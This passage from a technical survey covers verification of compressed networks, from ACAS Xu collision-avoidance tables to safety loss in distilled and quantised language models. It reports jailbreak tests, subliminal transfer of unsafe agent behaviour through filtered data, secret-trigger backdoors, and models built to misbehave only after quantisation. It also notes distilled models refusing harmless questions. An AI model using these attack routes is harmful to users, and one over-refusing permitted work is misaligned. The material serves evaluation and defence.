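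Jeannin and colleagues proved that a system which issues only acceptable advisories never causes a collision, however long the encounter lasts, if the aircraft move as their model assumes. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore only have to show that every advisory from the network is acceptable. This is refinement, with the rule for acceptable advisories in place of the source program. As with the ten properties, the check covers single decisions, but Jeannin and colleagues' theorem connects those decisions to the safety of the whole encounter.

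The limits on acceptable advisories depend on squares and products of the inputs, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle. The researchers' tool replaces these curved limits with straight lines, uses a standard verifier to look for violations, and then checks with exact formulas whether each violation is real. One of the proofs would have failed without this exact check.

The tests covered eight networks, each for a different previous advisory, with an intruder in level flight. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in less than half an hour. The other six failed. In one example, the system ordered the aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then ordered it to descend at that rate, and the aircraft collided six seconds later. The tool also mapped all the inputs on which each network fails, producing about 5,000 to 49,000 regions per network. Engineers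 could use these regions to retrain the networks or decide where they need a fallback.

Even the two successful proofs are limited. They leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a less thorough search found violations in both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The system also switches to another network when its advisory changes, so an encounter that starts with a safe network may continue with an unsafe one.

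### Checking the networks against the table

Damour and colleagues take the table itself as the requirement, because aviation authorities have already accepted it as part of a standard. They divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box l, they require

decisions NN(l) ⊆ decisions LUT(l)

NN is the network and LUT is the lookup table. Anywhere in the box, the network may give only advisories that the table could give in that box. If all the corners have "strong left", the network must advise "strong left" throughout the box. If some corners have "strong left" and others "weak left", the network may give either. This is refinement again, and it avoids the problem with top-1 equivalence near decision boundaries, because the network does not have to switch advisories at exactly the same point as the table.

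A fast verifier, DeepPoly, settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes per network. Two slower but exact solvers then took 48 to 63 hours to check the rest. Damour and colleagues keep the part of the original table that covers each box where the requirement fails. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the stored part of the table, and otherwise it uses the network. The combined system therefore meets the requirement in every box, and a worse network only requires storing more of the table.

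Each failed box takes 24 bytes, enough for two opposite corners with three coordinates each. The failed boxes took 974 kilobytes (about 40,600 boxes) for a network of the earlier design and about 4 kilobytes (roughly 170 boxes) for each of Damour and colleagues' two new networks. Other researchers report different figures for this system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the fallbacks of the two new networks, and Boniol and colleagues put the complete system at 65 megabytes or more.

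The guarantee covers 304,000 boxes, all with the drone at 438 feet per second, the intruder at 414, and both aircraft at the same altitude. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case, but many of Bak and Tran's collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, which a check at two nearly equal speeds would not cover. Boniol and colleagues' version of the table has 12 values, and therefore 11 intervals, for each aircraft's speed. Covering every pair of intervals would multiply the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need at least eight months per network, without considering other altitudes.

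Without a fallback, a network's overall agreement with the table can be high even if it often disagrees on entries that call for a turn, because most entries do not. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their version of the table. The networks agreed with it on 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but on only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. The networks may have learned from a different version of the table, which would explain some of the disagreement.

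Agreement on the best advisory may also be insufficient when the sensors are uncertain. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu then considers several possible situations and adds up each advisory's scores, weighted by how likely each situation is. Suppose two situations are equally likely and the scores are costs:

| | Left turn | Right turn | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, situation 1 | 1 | 2 | Left |
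| Table, situation 2 | 10 | 2 | Right |
| Table, average | 5.5 | 2 | Right |
| Network, situation 1 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| Network, situation 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Right |
| Network, average | 1.75 | 2 | Left |

The network's advice matches the table's in both situations, but when it is unclear which situation applies, the network recommends the opposite turn from the table. To rule this out, engineers would also have to bound the errors in the scores.

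Christensen and colleagues use a fallback with simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They run each network on every entry of its table and store the entries it gets wrong. The networks were right on at least 97% of entries. Each network and its stored entries together were smaller than the original table, by a factor of almost 1,000 for horizontal advisories and more than 10 for vertical ones. This is much simpler than analysing boxes, but it guarantees agreement only at the table's entries. For the guarantee to hold in flight, the software would have to round each situation to the nearest entry before using the network.

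Networks may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the table with binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees that store identical branches only once. Each of the five 944-megabyte parts shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, for a total of about 12 megabytes. That is roughly five times the size of the 45 networks, but the diagrams gave the correct advisory for every entry. They were also faster on average than the networks on a desktop computer. However, the diagrams can't handle several intruders at once, because they store only the best advisory and not the scores that ACAS Xu has to combine in that case.

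### Did the compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran compare the networks with random simulations, not with the table, so their results do not show whether the table would have prevented the collisions. Replaying the same encounters with the table in control would test this.

Their examples suggest different causes. Bak and Tran think the system may need a longer range to prevent collisions in which the drone is too slow to escape. If the table has the same range as the networks, a perfect copy of it might have failed too. The collision at the jump from −180 to 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks, since engineers can give both angles the same scores in a table. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that this jump causes many of the errors in their horizontal networks, and suggest giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself.

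Julian and colleagues did compare their single network with the table, in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor errors. The network's advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of the table's situations, but its estimated collision risk was 18% lower (1.27 against 1.55 per 10,000 encounters). In one encounter, the network avoided a collision that the table did not, by advising a turn slightly earlier. They attribute this to the network's smooth outputs, since the table uses the nearest entry. The simulations measure average risk, so their results are compatible with Bak and Tran's rare collisions.

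Irfan and colleagues ran the same closed-loop analysis on the table and the networks of ACAS sXu, with the drone at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart with the networks and 781 feet apart with the table. When they allowed turn rates to be off by up to 0.1 degrees per second, the proven distances fell to 819 and 410 feet, so only the networks still provably kept the aircraft above the 500-foot limit. These are lower bounds from an approximate method, so the table may keep the aircraft further apart than the proof shows, but the analysis gives no sign that compression made this system less safe.

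The evidence of faults in the tables themselves is stronger. Jeannin and colleagues compared the vertical ACAS X table for airliners with the advisories they had proved safe. In about 15 billion of 648.6 billion situations (2.3% to 2.4%, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts), the table gave an advisory that could lead to a collision although a safer one was available. In one example, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table's advisory not to climb made it level off and collide about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to correct them.

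Some of these cases may be false alarms. The comparison assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the pilot follows the same advisory indefinitely, but the real system can change its advisory a second later. The comparison also ignores adjustments the system makes in flight.

Boniol and colleagues found a similar problem in the ACAS Xu table. Four of the ten open-loop properties that researchers had proved for some of the networks fail in two or three of the table's five parts. Unless the networks learned from a different version of the table, they satisfy requirements that their source violates, and a perfect copy of the table would have failed the test. The properties may also be wrong, since the researchers who wrote them did not derive them from the aviation standard.

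A faithful copy of either table would therefore have reproduced its faults. As one remedy, Jeannin and colleagues propose checking each advisory in flight against those they have proved safe and replacing it if necessary, much as Zhu and colleagues' guard does for a network. This would work for advisories from either a table or a network, as long as both aircraft flew as the proof assumes.

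## Language models: measuring what distillation and quantisation keep

Researchers could check the collision-avoidance networks against a table, entry by entry. For a language model, engineers can only send the same requests to the source and the copy, judge the answers (usually with another language model), and compare how often each refuses the requests it should refuse.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

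Developers usually distil into an existing small model, which may already have learned to refuse harmful requests. Distillation can therefore leave the student less safe than its teacher, less safe than it was before, or both. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to test the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after distillation.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested all three in one case. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The student was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4o judged safe.

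| Test | R1 (teacher) | Student | Llama 3.3 (student before distillation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
| 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4 | 22.3 | 27.1 |
| 500 requests to run unsafe code | 49.6 | 43.2 | 70.4 |
| 200 phishing conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The student did worse than Llama 3.3 on every test, but worse than its teacher on only two. The gap with Llama 3.3 also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On the first test, the student scored more than 20 points lower on safety than Llama 3.3 in categories such as security risks, but 11 points higher on hateful content. The student fully answered 94.8% of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama 3.3, so it hadn't simply become more willing to answer.

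Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested six R1 students on risky questions in Chinese. On average the students refused 59.4% of them, against 60.7% for the models listed as their starting points, but harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. More than half of that drop came from one small mathematics model that had given harmful answers particularly often before distillation. The teacher refused 67.6% of the questions and gave no harmful answers, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

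Two of the six students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave harmful answers about 1% of the time, while the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues compared them with gave none. This comparison is not sound evidence of damage from distillation, because those Qwen models had been through instruction training, which usually includes learning to refuse. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that DeepSeek built these two students from the versions without that training, so they may never have had the refusals they appear to have lost.

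The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did start from an instruction-trained model, so its loss of safety is real. Li, Zhen and colleagues found a much larger loss when they added text encouraging the model to comply with each request. On one test set, the share of harmful responses rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% afterwards.

Part of a teacher's safety may also come from outside its weights. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts R1's unsafe answers at around 10% with the company's external risk-control system and above 20% without it. A student trained on R1's answers doesn't come with that system, so the fair comparison is with R1's rate without it.

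### Distilling on harmless data

The R1 students learned from a large mixture of data that outsiders can't inspect in full. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model of the same family into each, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. They also trained each small model on the same instructions without a teacher. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

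| Student | Before | Ordinary training | Distillation | Distillation without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

All three students became less safe, although the training data contained nothing harmful. But ordinary training damaged Qwen's safety about as much as distillation did. On another test set, SORRY-Bench, Gemma's compliance rose from 16% to 51% with distillation and to 53% with ordinary training. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on data without refusals, rather than from imitating a teacher. Llama's result on HarmBench is the main exception.

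The last column shows a possible remedy. Chat models normally receive special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When Budathoki and colleagues left these markers out during distillation and restored them for the test, the students kept more of their refusals. But the students also learned less, scoring about 24 on a measure of answer quality, compared with 29.

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the format in which the student sees the data. Students with mismatched formats may instead have learned less from their teachers, which would fit the results at least as well. When only the teacher or only the student saw the markers, compliance on HarmBench stayed within 1.3 points of its starting value for both Llama and Gemma. It rose when the formats matched, even if neither included the markers.

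A student can become less safe even when its training data consists of refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students trained on about 28,000 harmful prompts in several languages, each paired with a refusal from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe on 3,150 prompts from a different test set, so the training had not taught them to refuse harmful prompts in general.

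Distillation can also make a model too cautious. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. The distilled models leaked less private information, partly because they refused more. A test that counts only harmful answers would record the added caution as an improvement.

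Some of the difference between teacher and student appears to come from the student's original model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that distilled students sometimes fall back on unsafe behaviour from that model even when they can produce a safe answer. It suggests generating several answers and discarding those that look most like the original model's.

Another remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. As in DAgger, the student then learns what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), this method preserved more of a safety-trained teacher's resistance to attacks than training on the teacher's answers did, though the experiment used models with only 1.7 billion parameters.

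### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the students have lost behaviour that their developers wanted to keep. They can also pick up behaviour that nobody intended to pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they call subliminal learning, in which a teacher's preference reaches the student through data that has nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

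1. Tell a model that it loves a certain animal, say owls.
2. Ask it to continue 30,000 lists of random numbers.
3. Remove every continuation that contains anything except properly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the model on these lists, without telling it anything about owls.
5. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

The control was another copy trained on lists from a model with no special instruction. The effect held for several animals and was larger for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier did hardly better than chance at telling one teacher's lists from the control's.

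The effect varied between models. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters hardly changed.

A toy example shows how a trait could pass from teacher to student this way. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number tasks is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b by 1, which also raises its output on number tasks by 1. The student starts with the original weights and is trained to match the teacher's new output on number tasks. Ordinary training changes a and b equally, because they affect the sum equally, so each rises by 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on number tasks, and its preference for owls has risen by half as much as the teacher's.

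Raising a by 1 and leaving b unchanged would have matched the teacher just as well, without any effect on owls. How closely the student fits the training data therefore doesn't determine what else it learns.

The argument extends to larger models if the changes are small. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the common starting weights, and let J be the matrix that lists how much each weight affects each output on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

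Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. The calculation requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise Δ and J don't describe the student.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that using a different starting model makes the effect much weaker but does not prevent it, contrary to what many people had concluded. They ran thousands of trials with small Pythia models and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% did, and among those students the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in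 a different order, 19% did, and among those students the typical increase was 0.8 points and the largest was 61.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it with all weights trained, though in a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the trait as a fixed shift in the teacher's internal activations. Every student learned this shift, including those whose answers didn't change.

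Nief and colleagues also trained a student from a teacher that favoured wolves, with Qwen's usual opening instruction in place. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. A safety test that leaves out the instruction used in training could miss most of such a trait.

Unsafe behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through filtered data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned from the filtered records of an agent with unsafe habits. Their rate of unsafe actions rose by 34 points in one setting, and in another it was 20 points above that of a matched control. The results varied a lot between training runs. The students' scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed close to the original model's, so a capability test would not have revealed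 the problem.

Stricter filtering may not help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a biased teacher's accurate paraphrases of other texts. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when the texts contradicted the preference. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned behaviour could pass to the student even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text itself. The teacher determined the direction of the change, and the data determined its size. Developers therefore need to test the teacher for unwanted behaviour as well as inspect its data.

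### What quantisation changes

Quantisation only rounds the model's weights and involves no new examples. The damage is fairly predictable when very few bits are used. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits per weight. Attacks succeeded more often at each step down with every quantisation method tested, and the success rate rose most steeply from 4 to 3 bits.

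Most people who run a model on a laptop use a version quantised to about 4 bits, and the evidence on how this affects safety is mixed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) notes that earlier audits disagree even about whether quantised models refuse more or less. One audit of 66 quantised models found that no method was consistently the safest. Kadadekar's audit found large losses of refusals in other copies, but no copy in the popular Q4_K_M format changed its refusal rate by more than 3 points.

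Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. The first test gave each model a harmful request and the opening words of a compliant answer, which it could continue or break off. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of these requests at 4 bits, against 18.0% at full precision. The second test used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. After quantisation, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

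To find the cause, Kaya made further copies with errors of the same size in a different pattern. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights shifted some copies by several points, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error also reversed the change in behaviour. So the shifts depended on the particular errors, and two 4-bit copies of one model can differ in safety because different software rounded them. The Q4_K_M copies showed no shift for either Qwen or Llama.

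A safety test therefore applies only to the file that was tested, and users can't tell much from a "4-bit" label about how a model will behave. General measures of quality didn't predict the shifts either. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, damaged Qwen's ability to predict text the most, yet left its behaviour in the first test almost unchanged. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantisation.

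In *Q-resafe*, retraining a quantised model on safety examples made attacks succeed less often. Zhang and colleagues also trained the distilled R1 students on about 50,000 examples of safe behaviour and reasoning. After this training, the average refusal rate rose from 59% to 67%, harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, and scores on reasoning tests changed by no more than about 5 points.

For quantisation, it may take less work to try another format and test again. But if engineers make ten copies and keep the one with the best safety score, some of its advantage is probably luck, so they should test it on new prompts.

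### Flips

A copy can have the same refusal rate as its source and still refuse different requests. Suppose the source and the copy each refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts:

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| Source refuses | 920 | 30 |
| Source complies | 30 | 20 |

Both models refuse 95% of the prompts, but the copy has lost 30 refusals and gained 30 others, so the models disagree on 6% of them. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that gains and losses often cancelled out in compressed models, so accuracy hardly changed even though the answers were noticeably different from the original models'.

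Flips matter if the lost and new refusals differ in seriousness. For example, the 30 lost refusals might all concern weapons and the 30 new ones mild insults. Flips also matter to a company that has checked particular prompts by hand, because those results no longer hold for the copy.

Most flips happen where the source was undecided. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this for reward models, which score answers so that developers can tell which of two is better. Let m be the difference between the two scores at full precision, and suppose quantisation adds a random error to it with a typical size of σ. The preference flips when the error is larger than the difference and has the opposite sign. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability is

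P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With σ = 0.1, a preference with a difference of 0.1 flips 16% of the time. At 0.2 the figure is 2.3%, and at 0.3 it is about 0.1%. The formula matched the measurements well, and at least 89% of flips in every setting occurred where the difference was less than 2σ. One 4-bit model changed 2.7% of its decisions, while its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

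Here the margin rule gives a probability instead of a guarantee. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which the reference model was less than 70% confident made up 16% of the test but 86% of one 4-bit copy's flips. The copy also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the reference was at least 90% confident. VeryDiff completed proofs of this kind of agreement for small networks, but no such proof is possible here because those 11 flips make the claim false.

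Developers often report how far a compressed model's probabilities move on average, rather than how many of its choices change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns that the mathematical bound linking the two is loose. It allows several times more changed choices than real compression causes, so it is better to count them.

### Comparing a copy with its source

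Some flips occur under changes that ought to be harmless. Kaya's 8-bit copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but the judged result changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rates moved by about a percentage point at most. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* reports that a different software engine, a restart or a change in how many requests the computer handles together can also cause flips. Engineers can therefore learn little from a raw count of flips until they know how many to expect from such changes alone.

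It is more useful to test whether the changes favour one side. If quantisation had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a lost refusal or a gained one. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split of 30 lost and 30 gained would be unsurprising, but one at least as uneven as 39 lost and 21 gained would occur less than 5% of the time. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the 4-bit Llama model stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

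A balanced split doesn't prove that the rates are equal. The standard error of the difference in refusal rates, for b lost refusals and c gained ones among n prompts, is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For 30 and 30 among 1,000, the standard error is √60/1,000, or about 0.77 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, so the copy's true refusal rate could be about 1.5 points lower than the source's. Engineers need to decide before the test how large a loss they will accept. Kaya, for example, counted two models as equivalent only if the difference was clearly within 5 points.

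McNemar's test can also miss changes that cancel out. *Instability Floors* (2026) shows by simulation that the test almost never detects an effect that raises the rate for half of the cases and lowers it equally for the rest. If a model loses refusals on prompts about weapons and gains as many on prompts about insults, engineers will notice only if they examine each topic separately, with enough prompts in each.

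Putting these points together, a careful comparison could go as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests on each topic, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble them.
2. Give every prompt to both models with the same opening instruction, chat markers, sampling settings and length limit. Use the file and software that users will get.
3. Do the same with a copy that should behave identically, such as an 8-bit version, to see how many flips occur anyway.
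4. Have a judge label the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and check a sample by hand.
5. Count lost and gained refusals for each topic, and compare the difference with the limit chosen beforehand.

The fourth step deserves more effort than it usually gets. Kaya labelled 800 answers by hand and compared the labels with the automatic judge's. For Qwen2.5-3B in the first test, the judge labelled 21% of answers harmful and Kaya labelled 38% harmful. Many answers began with a warning, started to comply and then hit the length limit, and the judge tended to count these as safe. Both sets of labels showed that quantisation had made this model more harmful, but the increase was 6 percentage points by the judge's labels and 19 by Kaya's.

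### Checking which model a service runs

A company may test one copy of a model and then serve another, by mistake or to save money. Users usually can't inspect a hosted model's weights, so they have to work from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, treats detecting such a swap as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects answers from a trusted reference model and from the service, using the same prompts and sampling settings, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

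The test measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. It then combines three averages:

D = (similarity within the reference's answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, with a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference answers A 90% of the time, and the service 60%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the service with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. D is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If both models answered A equally often, D would be zero. An estimate of D from a limited sample will usually differ from zero even then, so the tester can pool the two sets of answers and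 split them at random many times to see how large D gets by chance.

Later tests need fewer requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among answers from a local copy of the reference model, usually 100 of them according to *DiFR* (2025). If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that cluster near one end suggest a different model. This rank test was better than earlier tests at detecting a service that had replaced some of Gemma-2-9b-it's answers with those of a 4-bit copy. *DiFR* compares outputs generated with the same random seed, which is a stricter check but requires synchronised seeds.

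A test can also be too sensitive. Honest companies run the same model on different chips and software, which slightly changes the probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first measuring how much legitimate versions differ. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest services in the experiment. It needed a few hundred requests to detect services that had swapped the model in 10% of answers.

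These tests can confirm that a service still runs the copy that passed the safety tests, and they might catch a fault like the one that affected Claude's token selection. They are less suitable for approving a new copy. A quantised model has a different distribution from its source, so a powerful enough test will always reject it, whether or not it is safe. Passing doesn't prove safety either. If the service behaves differently on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of including none of those prompts.

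### What a clean test can show

The bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean trials, mentioned earlier, comes from finding the highest rate p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. For independent trials, this rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) refers to a well-known 1983 discussion of the problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

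To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, engineers need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) trials without a failure, rounded up. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) also includes this formula. The formula gives 299 trials for a rate of one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000. If one of n trials fails, the bound weakens to about 4.7/n, which is one in 630 for 3,000 trials.

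One in 1,000 is a weak guarantee for a popular service. If users send a million requests of the tested kind each day, it allows 1,000 harmful answers a day. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that large-scale use turns unlikely events into certainties. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would take about 30 million clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites research from 1993 that identified this obstacle for ordinary software.

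The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If engineers run 100 prompts 30 times each, they have 3,000 answers but only 100 independent prompts. Even if they see no failures, the model could still fail on up to 3% of prompts of this kind. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI companies' reports count trials in different ways. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A published failure rate of 0% means little unless the company says how many trials it ran and how it chose them.

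Errors by the judge loosen the bound further. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, as it roughly did for Qwen2.5-3B, 3,000 trials in which it detects no harmful answers show only that the rate of harmful answers is below about one in 500.

Most seriously, the bound covers only inputs like those sampled. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears, random prompts will almost certainly never contain that phrase, however many the engineers use.

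## What cannot be proved about a learned target

Language models are too large for today's verifiers, but verifiers are improving. Other obstacles to a proof are more lasting. Some follow from theorems about networks and programs in general, and others arise because there is no exact requirement to prove. People often overstate what the theorems imply.

### No general theorem about training

A compiler's correctness proof relies on its translation rules, and training has none. Training produces weights that gave a low error on a sample, but low error there is compatible with any behaviour on inputs outside the sample.

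Three extra neurons are enough to demonstrate this. Suppose the operator's target speed is fixed, and engineers compare the copy of the motor controller with its source at every whole number of revolutions per minute. Now add this to the copy's output, where x is the shaft speed:

8 × [ReLU(x − 1,500) − 2 ReLU(x − 1,500.5) + ReLU(x − 1,501)]

The expression is zero at speeds up to 1,500 and from 1,501 onwards, but it rises to 4 at 1,500.5. If the source commands 7 volts at that speed, the copy commands 11, even though the two match exactly at every speed the engineers sampled.

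Statistical learning theory can bound a copy's average error on new inputs drawn the same way as the sample, but the 10-volt rule applies even to the worst input. As with ReachNN, a fine enough grid of samples gives a guarantee if engineers limit how steeply both networks' outputs can change. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values per input, the grid has 100,000 points for a network with five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a digit classifier with 784 pixels.

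None of this prevents a proof about one particular copy. The validator wrapper still works, but it also discards good copies that the validator cannot analyse. Among heavily pruned digit classifiers it would discard many good copies, since VeryDiff left about three quarters of the claims about such classifiers unsettled.

### Why equivalence is hard to prove

A single input can prove that two networks disagree, because anyone can run both on it and compare the outputs, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof of agreement that works in every case. Problems whose counterexamples can be checked quickly form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are called coNP-complete. A fast method for any coNP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Teuber and colleagues proved in 2021 that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete,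 and in 2024 that checking top-1 equivalence is too.

For exact equivalence, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short proof that turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to make a formula true, for example:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

Each bracket is a clause. This formula is true when a and b are both true. If clauses can have three parts, nobody knows a fast method that solves every such puzzle. Wurm's network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and works as follows:

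1. Compute a value for "a" that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 up to 1, and a value for "not a" that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.5 down to 0. Do the same for the other variables.
2. For each clause, add the values of its parts and cap the sum at 1.
3. Add up the results for all the clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, this total is the number of satisfied clauses.
4. Output ReLU(total − (m − 1)), where m is the number of clauses. The result is 1 if all clauses are satisfied and 0 if any of them fails.

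With a = b = 1, the formula above gives a total of 3 and an output of ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. If we add a fourth clause, (not a or not b), each of the four combinations of true and false violates exactly one clause, so the total is always 3 and the output is ReLU(3 − 3) = 0.

Fractional inputs can't raise the output above zero either. The value for "a" is positive only if the input is above 0.5, and the value for "not a" only if it is below 0.5. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 therefore satisfies every clause that had a positive value, so the total is never higher at a fractional input than at the rounded one.

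The formula therefore has no satisfying combination exactly when the network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero. A program that could quickly decide whether any two networks are equivalent could also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

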